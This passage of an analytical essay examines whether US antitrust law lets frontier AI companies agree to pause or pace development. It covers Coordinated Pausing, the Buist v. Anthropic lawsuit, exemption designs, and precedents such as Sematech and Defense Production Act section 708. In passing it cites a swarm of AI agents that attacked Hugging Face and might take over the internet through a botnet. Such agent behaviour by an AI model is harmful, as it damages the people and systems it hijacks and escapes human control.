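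OpenAI's charter comes close to the legal limit by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is about to build human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if others verifiably did so raises a similar problem. The offer alone commits no other company, but if OpenAI had accepted it, a plaintiff could have called the exchange an agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that subscribers sued in September on roughly that theory.

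### Why courts distrust limits on output

When competitors agree to sell less, customers bid up the price of what is left, so the effect is much like that of an agreement to charge more. An AI slowdown would differ a little because the companies would keep selling their existing models, but customers would be paying for older models than competition would have given them. Felstead counts limits on developing a product, as well as limits on selling it, as output restrictions.

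The football case began when the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, limited how many games its members could show on television. A group of colleges negotiated its own contract with the network NBC, and the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on price and output per se, because such agreements are very likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason instead because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, such as the number of players. The NCAA still lost, because without the cap colleges would have shown many more games and networks would have paid less for them.

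AI companies would struggle to use the same exception because they already build and sell models without agreeing on a pace. Felstead suggests that courts may still hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with. That seems to misread the opinion. The Court wrote that its decision did not rest on inexperience, and that the danger of competitors limiting price or output is generally enough to justify the per se rule, regardless of the industry's special features. It also noted that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

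Even under the rule of reason, companies would have trouble defending a pause on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price. They could not give a client a price for comparison until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court never examined whether this was true, and in 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not need to, because a court applying the rule of reason considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Court called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that an industry that thinks competition doesn't suit it should take the argument to Congress. A judge who followed this reasoning could accept all of AI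 companies' claims about the danger and still rule against them.

Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. The scale of the harm does set AI apart, but the harm to outsiders is a weaker distinction, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

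The companies would probably do better to argue that their agreement is narrow. The engineers' rule applied to every project, simple or complicated, and could protect the public only by keeping prices up. The Court left the society free to propose a rule aimed more closely at deceptively low bids. By analogy, an agreement to pause to fix one dangerous capability would be more likely to be upheld than a general agreement to develop AI more slowly.

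### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*. In Felstead's account it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
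4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and add precautions.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

The legal problem arises at step 3, where a company stops because of a rival's model. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in why the other developers would stop.

| Version | Who promises what to whom | Antitrust risk |
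| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody promises anything, but the public puts pressure on each company | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Each company promises the others to have its models tested, report failures and pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company promises an auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Lower than for an agreement, but substantial |
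| Legal requirement | Nobody promises anything, because the law requires each company to pause | None under US antitrust law |

Suppose company A finds that its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, while company B is training a similar model. Under voluntary pausing, A stops and B learns of it from the news. B may also stop if it fears the same danger or the public's reaction, but it is free to continue and overtake A.

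Under a pausing agreement, one company has to stop because it promised another that it would. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a plain output restriction, since the companies are agreeing to limit research, development and supply.

With a mutual auditor, A and B each sign a contract with the same outside body, not with each other. The auditor runs the tests and tells both companies to stop. Felstead thinks the companies could make a respectable case for applying the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion. But B has promised to stop when A's model fails, and courts can find an agreement among competitors who deal only with a common intermediary if each signs up knowing that the others are doing the same.

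The companies could reduce the risk by having the auditor stop only the developer whose own model failed. Each company would then be paying for a safety inspection without making any commitment that depended on a rival. But B could keep training until its own model failed, so the companies would also lose most of the coordination.

A legal requirement solves both problems. A company that stops because a statute requires it to has not conspired, and it knows that its rivals have the same duty. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A statute can also protect an agreement without requiring it, as the Defense Production Act does for some voluntary agreements that the president approves.

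All four versions deal with a pause that follows a failed test. Pacing, in which companies agree to run their research below full speed, would be harder to defend because they would have no particular defect to fix and no obvious point at which to end the slowdown.

### The features that make a pause work

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies have to notify one another, submit to inspections and face penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A plaintiff could use the inspection reports to show what the companies had agreed, and the penalties to show that they intended to keep to it. In the football case, the trial judge described the NCAA as a "classic cartel" that set production limits and had ways to punish members who strayed from them.

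In a stag hunt, each company would slow down if it were confident the other would too. Verification gives them that confidence, and penalties make cheating less attractive. A vague understanding between executives would be harder to prove in court, but it would give each company much less reason to trust the other.

Notification can also give a rival commercially sensitive information. If A tells B that its best model has failed a test, B learns that A's next release will be late. Felstead lists projected release dates among the kinds of such information that can help rivals soften competition, and notes that access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer similar details.

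Embedded evaluators could provide some verification without an agreement between companies. If an evaluator inside Anthropic publicly reported that the company had slowed down, OpenAI could read the report and decide independently whether to slow down too. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperation with less legal risk

Most safety cooperation does not limit any company's output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) lists examples such as joint testing, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, exchanging research methods and setting technical standards. Felstead thinks, in his longer paper, that most such work would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in 2025, when each ran its own evaluations on the other's models, but only on those already public. Felstead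 suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models, where the tests could have prevented more harm.

The law protects companies most clearly when they share information about cyberattacks. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing it, and Congress passed a law protecting the practice the next year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, notes that the 2014 statement still stands but fits AI poorly. The statement deals with technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses, but AI developers also need to share ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

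The companies have been cautious even about defending themselves against distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect distillation, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes later testimony by the forum's director that members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. If American companies won't discuss countering distillation together, they are unlikely to discuss slowing down.

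Standards are legally safe only while each company remains free to decide what to release. Companies can agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, but if they also agree that nobody will release a model that fails, the standard becomes a pausing agreement.

A fairly short delay could cause the same difficulty. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which several companies want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 executive order, but fear that doing so alone would put them at a disadvantage. If they agreed on 90 days, they would jointly delay their products by up to two more months, and antitrust fears would probably stop them from trying.

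### The tools companies can use now

A company can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review. According to Felstead, the department gives one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue. Even after the favorable answer, the department can change its mind. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both procedures often take months, which is too long for a company that has just found something dangerous. The delay matters less for a standing arrangement such as a mutual auditor, which companies could submit for review well before they needed it. In late 2025 Felstead wrote that no frontier developer had yet asked, possibly because a refusal to answer would leave the developer more exposed than before.

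The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies more protection. If companies sign a contract for a joint research venture and notify both agencies, a court must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Plaintiffs can then recover only their actual losses, and the companies may recover their legal fees if they win. The act covers joint experiments and testing, so it would probably protect two companies that designed safety tests together. Just Security argues that the act's formal contracts are poorly suited to fast-moving research.

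The act is much less useful for slowing down, because it excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of a product by a member of the venture. Felstead therefore doubts that it would cover a pause. He suggests amending it, but courts would still apply the rule of reason to any conduct Congress added. The engineers' case limits that test to effects on competition, so the companies would avoid the per se rule but still couldn't defend their agreement on safety grounds.

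For more than twenty years, companies could also rely on the agencies' guidelines for collaboration between competitors, published in 2000. These included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies considered very unlikely to do harm. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A research venture between Anthropic and OpenAI would have left three other American frontier developers, Google, Meta and xAI, and the agencies might have questioned whether those three were close enough behind to count as substitutes. A venture that included all five would have left no American competitor.

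The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, and offered no replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The FTC said it had received more requests for clarity about new kinds of collaboration, and it asked about topics including information sharing and algorithmic pricing.

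Several respondents to the inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, that safety testing and standards should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason and, where appropriate, get a safe harbor. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also asked for a safe harbor, but quoted with approval Abbott's view that it should exclude "naked agreements" on output. An agreement simply to slow down would probably count as one. The state attorneys general who responded opposed any bright-line safe harbor for information sharing, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

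The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still revising the old ones. In September, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

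### Whether present law is enough

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from antitrust law. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, perhaps with prompt review letters. Another suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting organization. Several distrusted Congress to write a sensible exemption, and one warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer at the firm Vinson & Elkins likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

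This view is convincing for testing, accident reports and technical standards, but much less so for a slowdown. The experts gave short, anonymous answers, and those who thought existing law sufficient did not explain how an agreement to delay products would escape the per se rule. Another expert objected to the whole approach, writing that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. That expert also wanted guidance, which might keep the two federal agencies from challenging a narrow pause but could not overrule the Supreme Court.

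### Why company lawyers stay cautious

Federal guidance would also leave others free to sue. Customers can sue, often in class actions, and normally recover three times their actual loss if they win. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or enforce their states' antitrust laws. Neither customers nor states have to follow a federal decision not to pursue a company, and federal priorities can change. The Department of Justice can also bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act.

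Damages could be large. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in their latest quarter, or $54 billion over six months at that rate. If they agreed to a six-month pause and a court found that customers had overpaid by 5% as a result, the loss would be $2.7 billion and the trebled damages about $8 billion. The 5% is only an illustration, and plaintiffs would have to prove what the unreleased models would have been worth to them.

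Even so, the commercial cost could be just as large. By the estimates given earlier, a one-month delay could cost Anthropic $3 billion to $14 billion in revenue over a year. A company prepared to lose that much for safety might also accept some risk of damages, particularly if it thought it had a good chance of winning. Its lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, as Felstead notes, and they can usually avoid the problem by advising against the agreement.

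It is hard to tell how much of the companies' reluctance is about antitrust. A Just Security article calls legal fears a central factor, but it was written by people who helped develop a bill that would remove those fears, and they concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. FTC chair Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Two companies that wanted to prove him wrong could design a mutual auditor scheme and ask the Department of Justice to review it. The review would take months and might end without a clear answer, but they would give up far less than by pausing.

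## Should companies get an antitrust exemption to slow down together?

A narrow, temporary exemption would probably do more good than harm, as long as a government official supervised it. Companies that joined a slowdown would no longer risk triple damages, and they could write penalties for cheating into a contract that a court would enforce, though the exemption couldn't force any company to join. The idea became a public dispute in September 2026, when, within a week, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a waiver, President Trump rejected the slowdown it was meant to allow, and customers sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

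### The request and the replies

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer lets them check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
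2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can check compliance.

The second step runs into antitrust law. Huamani reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. He didn't think officials had to take part, but he thought they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

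Amodei's competitors replied the same day. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the response a rare moment of agreement between competing labs.

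They disagreed about the antitrust exemption. Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

Washington was less receptive. Trump answered the essay with a series of posts declaring that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) recounts this approvingly in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that companies were free to slow down but should expect no waiver. Under that position, each company may slow down on its own, but each is afraid to do so.

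By November, Amodei was putting more weight on government. In the second part of his essay, he describes the second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlines principles for legislation. He also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", so any antitrust exemption he wants is for pacing development.

### Buist v. Anthropic

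On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which makes Grok) in a federal court in northern California. Their single claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* is that the four rivals broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

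The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' posts as the acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Lawyers usually have to reconstruct a secret conspiracy from emails and witnesses.

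The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had quietly met regularly in a working group since July, according to Levine (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. But the two executives run rival companies and took different positions, so reading their statements as one plan assumes the agreement that the plaintiffs have to prove. Even so, the case gives other executives a reason not to ask for permission in public.

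The plaintiffs' theory of harm is unusual too, because prices have not risen. They argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. If a six-month slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less, a subscriber would lose $6 over those six months, or $18 after a court tripled the damages. The plaintiffs concede that products have shown no effect yet, since models take months to develop, but they argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models.

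The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which would probably matter more than the money. Companies this large could survive the damages from a short slowdown, but an order forbidding them to coordinate on pace would rule out Amodei's second step unless Congress changed the law.

By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and the companies' responses were due in mid-October. Levine reports that the first case conference is set for 23 December. At the time of his report, no judge had certified a class or tested any of the allegations.

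Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He and Amodei both say they fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about who may decide to slow it down.

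### Do public promises amount to an agreement?

Rivals that slow down independently, even while watching one another, have made no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar conduct alone is not enough. A judge will therefore have to decide whether the September statements look like an exchange of promises or like several executives giving the same opinion.

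The exchange on evaluators was fairly clear, because Anthropic made a commitment and OpenAI publicly matched it. But letting inspectors into a company doesn't limit what it produces. The statements Levine quotes on speed are much vaguer. Altman said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which gives no rate, starting date or limit on computing power. Amodei had also described coordination on pace as a later step that would need government support. It is hard to see how his rivals could have accepted, within hours, an agreement he had said wasn't yet legally available.

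But speaking in public doesn't protect a company from antitrust action. In 2010 the FTC accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on an earnings call. U-Haul settled. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it, but private plaintiffs can't sue under the statute it uses.

The allegation about the working group is probably the most dangerous for the companies. A jury could infer an agreement from the meetings if the companies' representatives discussed when to train or release models, but the law generally allows them to cooperate on safety matters such as how to test models or give evaluators access. The plaintiffs will learn what was discussed only if the judge lets the case proceed to discovery, when the companies must hand over documents.

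I think the plaintiffs would struggle to prove an agreement from the public statements alone. Their case against SpaceXAI looks especially weak, because Lehane did not name it among the companies working together and its main contribution seems to have been Musk's three-word post.

### What an exemption would have to cover

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for conversations, but his second step also calls for limits. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI meet under the waiver to discuss the dangers of automated AI research, and a week later each cuts the computing power it uses for research by 30%. If the waiver covers only the meeting, a customer can still sue over the cuts. Either the waiver also has to cover the limits, or the companies have to end their talks by asking the government to impose them.

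It also matters who grants the exemption, because only Congress can stop customers and state attorneys general from suing under federal law. The table compares the main options and the terms each would need to work. These terms don't come from an official text.

| Option | Scope | Supervision | Expiry | Safeguards against talk of prices or customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption by statute | Specified limits on training or release, tied to a stated danger | An agency that approves each agreement and can cancel it | One or two years, unless Congress renews it | Companies lose protection if they discuss prices, customers or wages |
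| Safe harbour from the agencies | Joint testing and incident reports, perhaps a pause after a failed test | Justice Department and FTC, mostly afterwards | Whenever the agencies withdraw it | A written list of banned topics, with outside lawyers screening shared data |
| Talks chaired by government | Discussion and joint proposals, but no private limits | An official who sets the agenda and attends every meeting | A fixed date or the end of the talks | A government antitrust lawyer in the room and a ban on side meetings |
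| No change | Whatever present law allows | Courts | None | The threat of triple damages |

Only the statute would make a promise to slow down reliably binding, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. If OpenAI broke an unlawful pact today, Anthropic couldn't sue for the agreed penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing instead of slowing down gained a company 2 points if its rival slowed down and 3 points if its rival raced. An enforceable penalty worth more than 3 points would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. The companies would sign if they preferred slowing down together to racing together, but a developer that refused would face no penalty.

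Congress may be too slow. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, the danger could arrive between March and September 2027, before a bill that took a year to pass became law.

The agencies could act faster than Congress. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw once it is no longer useful. That flexibility makes guidance a good fit for joint testing, and an article in Lawfare suggests the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. But guidance is a poor basis for a slowdown, because a company that held back its next model could not be sure the guidance would last as long as the slowdown.

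The executive branch could convene government-chaired talks right away, and the companies could use them to ask for a binding limit. Antitrust law already protects companies that jointly petition the government, and the *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to such petitions. These talks seem the best route for an administration that wants a slowdown, but the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting one.

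I disagree with Amodei's view that the government need not take part. An official could stop a discussion of training limits from turning to release dates and prices. That official would also need the power to punish companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators have no such backing. An exemption that relied on evaluators alone would have the same weakness.

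American permission would not make an agreement legal abroad. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and has since written only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability. Companies that slowed down worldwide would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was legal in Europe.

### Is the request a ruse?

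In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They don't reject safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides real leadership.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of the companies' request for an antitrust waiver. Companies can already do most joint testing and incident reporting, and OpenAI started working with its rivals without waiting for permission. The companies could also have asked the Justice Department to review a specific plan before asking for a waiver. And a slowdown would restrict the products of companies that already lead the market, which is what a cartel would want.

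But a company that wanted a cartel would be unlikely to start by announcing it in an essay. This essay gave the plaintiffs the core of their case within six days. Current law is also a real obstacle to agreements that limit development. Felstead, who has no company to protect, wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. So the suspicion seems largely justified for safety conversations but much less so for limits on pace, where companies do need legal protection.

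Two of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for reasons beyond distrust of the companies. One thought regulation set in advance was the best way to deal with AI's dangers. This is persuasive as a long-term answer, since a law that bound every developer would make an exemption unnecessary, but it doesn't address what companies should do until such a law exists. The other worried that once officials accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, they will find it hard to reject other social goals as excuses. A statute confined to one named danger would limit that risk better than a court ruling, because a court's reasoning could spread to other industries. At least one of the experts wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, and feared a slippery slope without it.

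### Who gains from a slowdown

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, believes Amodei is sincerely worried about safety. But Thompson argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that slowing down would also solve business problems for the leading labs. Models have improved so fast that they have left what he calls overhangs, and slower progress would give the labs time to reduce them.

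One of Thompson's examples is the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. He had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to become very profitable because the best agents needed a model and a harness built together. He is now less sure, having built a harness himself, though with difficulty, and seen Microsoft use its own with models from several suppliers. If customers can swap one company's model for another's, the leading companies will find it harder to protect their profits. A slowdown might give them time to build products that customers find harder to leave, but it would also give other companies time to build better harnesses.

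Thompson's argument doesn't refute the case for a slowdown, because a company can profit from a measure that makes everyone safer. Even a sincere executive can propose a measure that mostly protects his market share. Congress can examine how a proposed limit would affect Amodei's competitors, even though it can't know his motives.

Suppose company A uses 100 units of computing power for research and company B uses 40. There are two simple ways to limit A to 50:

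| Rule | A's research computing | B's research computing | A's advantage over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Everyone cuts by half | 50 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| Nobody may exceed 50 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 times |

A proportional cut and a ceiling slow the leader by the same amount. The proportional cut preserves the leader's advantage, while the ceiling lets smaller companies catch up and doesn't restrict new entrants until they approach the frontier. That makes the ceiling much harder to use as a cartel. Whether a leader accepts the ceiling is also a test of its motive, because accepting means giving up some of its advantage for the sake of the slowdown.

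If A uses all 50 units of computing power freed from capabilities research to serve more customers, the slowdown could raise its profits with no safety benefit beyond the delay itself. Congress could require companies to put part of the freed computing power into alignment and security work, and let embedded evaluators check that they do.

### The charge that it helps China

Leavy calls the slowdown a gift to China. He argues that a country can win at AI by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Open-weight models raise separate problems, but in the race to superintelligence, the national lead shrinks if the American companies slow down and China doesn't.

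Amodei's reply that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead seems too optimistic unless something also slows China. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing. In November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline could help during an emergency, but it doesn't commit Chinese developers to any pace.

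The objection applies to a long slowdown, because an exemption alone doesn't reduce the lead. Congress could require the exemption to end if the lead fell below a set minimum. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead was about five months in the summer. With a three-month minimum, the companies could give up two months of it. They could run at half speed for four months or at four-fifths speed for ten, assuming that China kept advancing at everyone's previous pace.

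The companies would have a motive to exaggerate the remaining lead if they wanted to continue the slowdown, or to understate it if they wanted to get out. Because estimates of the lead vary so much with the choice of tests, Congress would have to name the agency that measures it and require that agency to choose its tests in advance, as CAISI does.

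## What happened when governments let competing firms coordinate in the past?

American governments have often let rival companies work together to produce more or research faster, and nuclear operators have shared safety knowledge for more than forty years. It is much rarer for governments to let rivals agree to produce less. The oil quotas introduced in the 1930s lasted for decades, but only because public officials set the limits and could seize oil from anyone who ignored them.

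| Case | What the firms did together | Who supervised | Enforcement | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penicillin, 1941–45 | Shared methods and expanded production | War Production Board | Control of materials and of the whole supply | Supply caught up with demand |
| Sematech, from 1987 | Joint research on making chips | Its members, with Defense Department money | Compulsory fees | Gave up its federal subsidy in the 1990s |
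| Pandemic agreement, 2020 | Planned the supply of medical goods | Federal Emergency Management Agency | Loss of antitrust protection | Five-year term, to August 2025 |
| Nuclear operators, from 1979 | Inspected one another's plants | Their own institute, with a federal regulator behind it | Peer pressure, insurance, shutdown orders | Still running |
| Carmakers, 1950s–1969 | Shared work on pollution controls | Nobody | None | Antitrust suit |
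| Recovery codes, 1933–35 | Set minimum prices and limited output | National Recovery Administration | Fines, seldom imposed | Supreme Court struck them down |
| Texas oil quotas, 1930s–1972 | Obeyed state limits on each well | State regulator and federal agents | Fines, prison, seizure of oil | Demand outgrew the limits |

### Producing and researching more

In 1941 several American drug companies were studying penicillin separately, and none could produce much of it. Federal research officials got Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to pool some of their results. A 1942 law let the chairman of the War Production Board protect joint work from antitrust prosecution by certifying that the war required it, and in 1943 the board took charge of penicillin manufacturing. According to the American Chemical Society's history of the drug, the board looked at more than 175 companies and picked 21. It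 gave them first claim on scarce building materials and decided where the penicillin went. Output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

The companies had little reason to cheat, because the government wanted all the penicillin they could make. An AI company that promised to slow down would have an incentive to break its promise.

Sematech is a peacetime example of competitors coordinating with government support. In the early 1980s, Japanese chipmakers were taking market share from American ones. In 1984 Congress unanimously passed the National Cooperative Research Act, the original version of today's law on joint research ventures. Three years later, 14 American companies, including Intel and IBM, founded Sematech to improve how they made chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how it worked. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a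 minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and lent engineers to a shared plant in Texas. The Defense Department covered almost half of the roughly $200 million annual budget. Sematech did not sell chips, and its members could spend whatever they liked on their own research.

In theory, Sematech could either raise its members' research spending, by committing them to work that benefits the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to the others, or lower it, by letting them share results. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for good and bad years in the industry. They found that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 the members in their sample spent 10.6% of sales on research. Without Sematech they would have spent about 12%, or some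 $300 million more, so the consortium cut total research spending by all the companies in the sample, including nonmembers, by about 9%.

That supports the sharing theory. In Irwin and Klenow's model, research that a company gets from the consortium can replace research it would have paid for itself. Suppose all 14 members are the same size. Each pays 1% of sales, the government matches it, and the pool equals 28% of one member's sales. If each pooled dollar replaces *θ* dollars of each member's own research, each member can cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales. Its total research spending, including the fee, then falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4% of sales implies that *θ* is about 0.09. Each pooled dollar therefore replaced about nine cents of research at each company, or about $1.20 across all 14.

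The estimate is fairly rough. The sample included only six of the 14 members, companies chose whether to join, and the method can't detect any effect on outsiders. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) described the effect as small and marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since the main estimates are all more than two and a half times their standard errors. It is much harder to say whether Sematech revived the American chip industry, because the dollar fell and the United States signed a chip trade agreement with Japan at about the same time.

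If AI companies pooled their alignment research, they might also do the same amount of it for less money and spend the savings on making models more capable. A pool meant to increase safety research would need a minimum contribution, as Sematech had, and probably a rule against members cutting their research outside the pool, which Sematech did not have.

Sematech initially made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in 1991. A safety consortium of the leading AI companies would face similar complaints if it kept its best methods to itself, and those complaints would be more justified, because a careless outsider could endanger everyone.

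### How section 708 works

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust liability when they join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. It is the closest thing American law has to a standing antitrust exemption for matters the president considers urgent. The original 1950 version gave companies complete immunity for anything the president asked of them under such an agreement. The law firm White & Case (2020) counts 30 agreements in the first year, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and trucks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress replaced the immunity in 1975 with a defense that companies can raise if sued or prosecuted.

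The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness programs. He can delegate this and most of what follows to a Senate-confirmed official.
2. That official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
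3. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after giving the public a chance to comment.
4. The official chairs meetings with the companies to draft an agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a verbatim transcript. The public can attend unless the official closes the meeting for a reason such as protecting trade secrets.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
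6. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The sponsoring official or the Attorney General can change or cancel it at any time.
7. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials repeat their findings.

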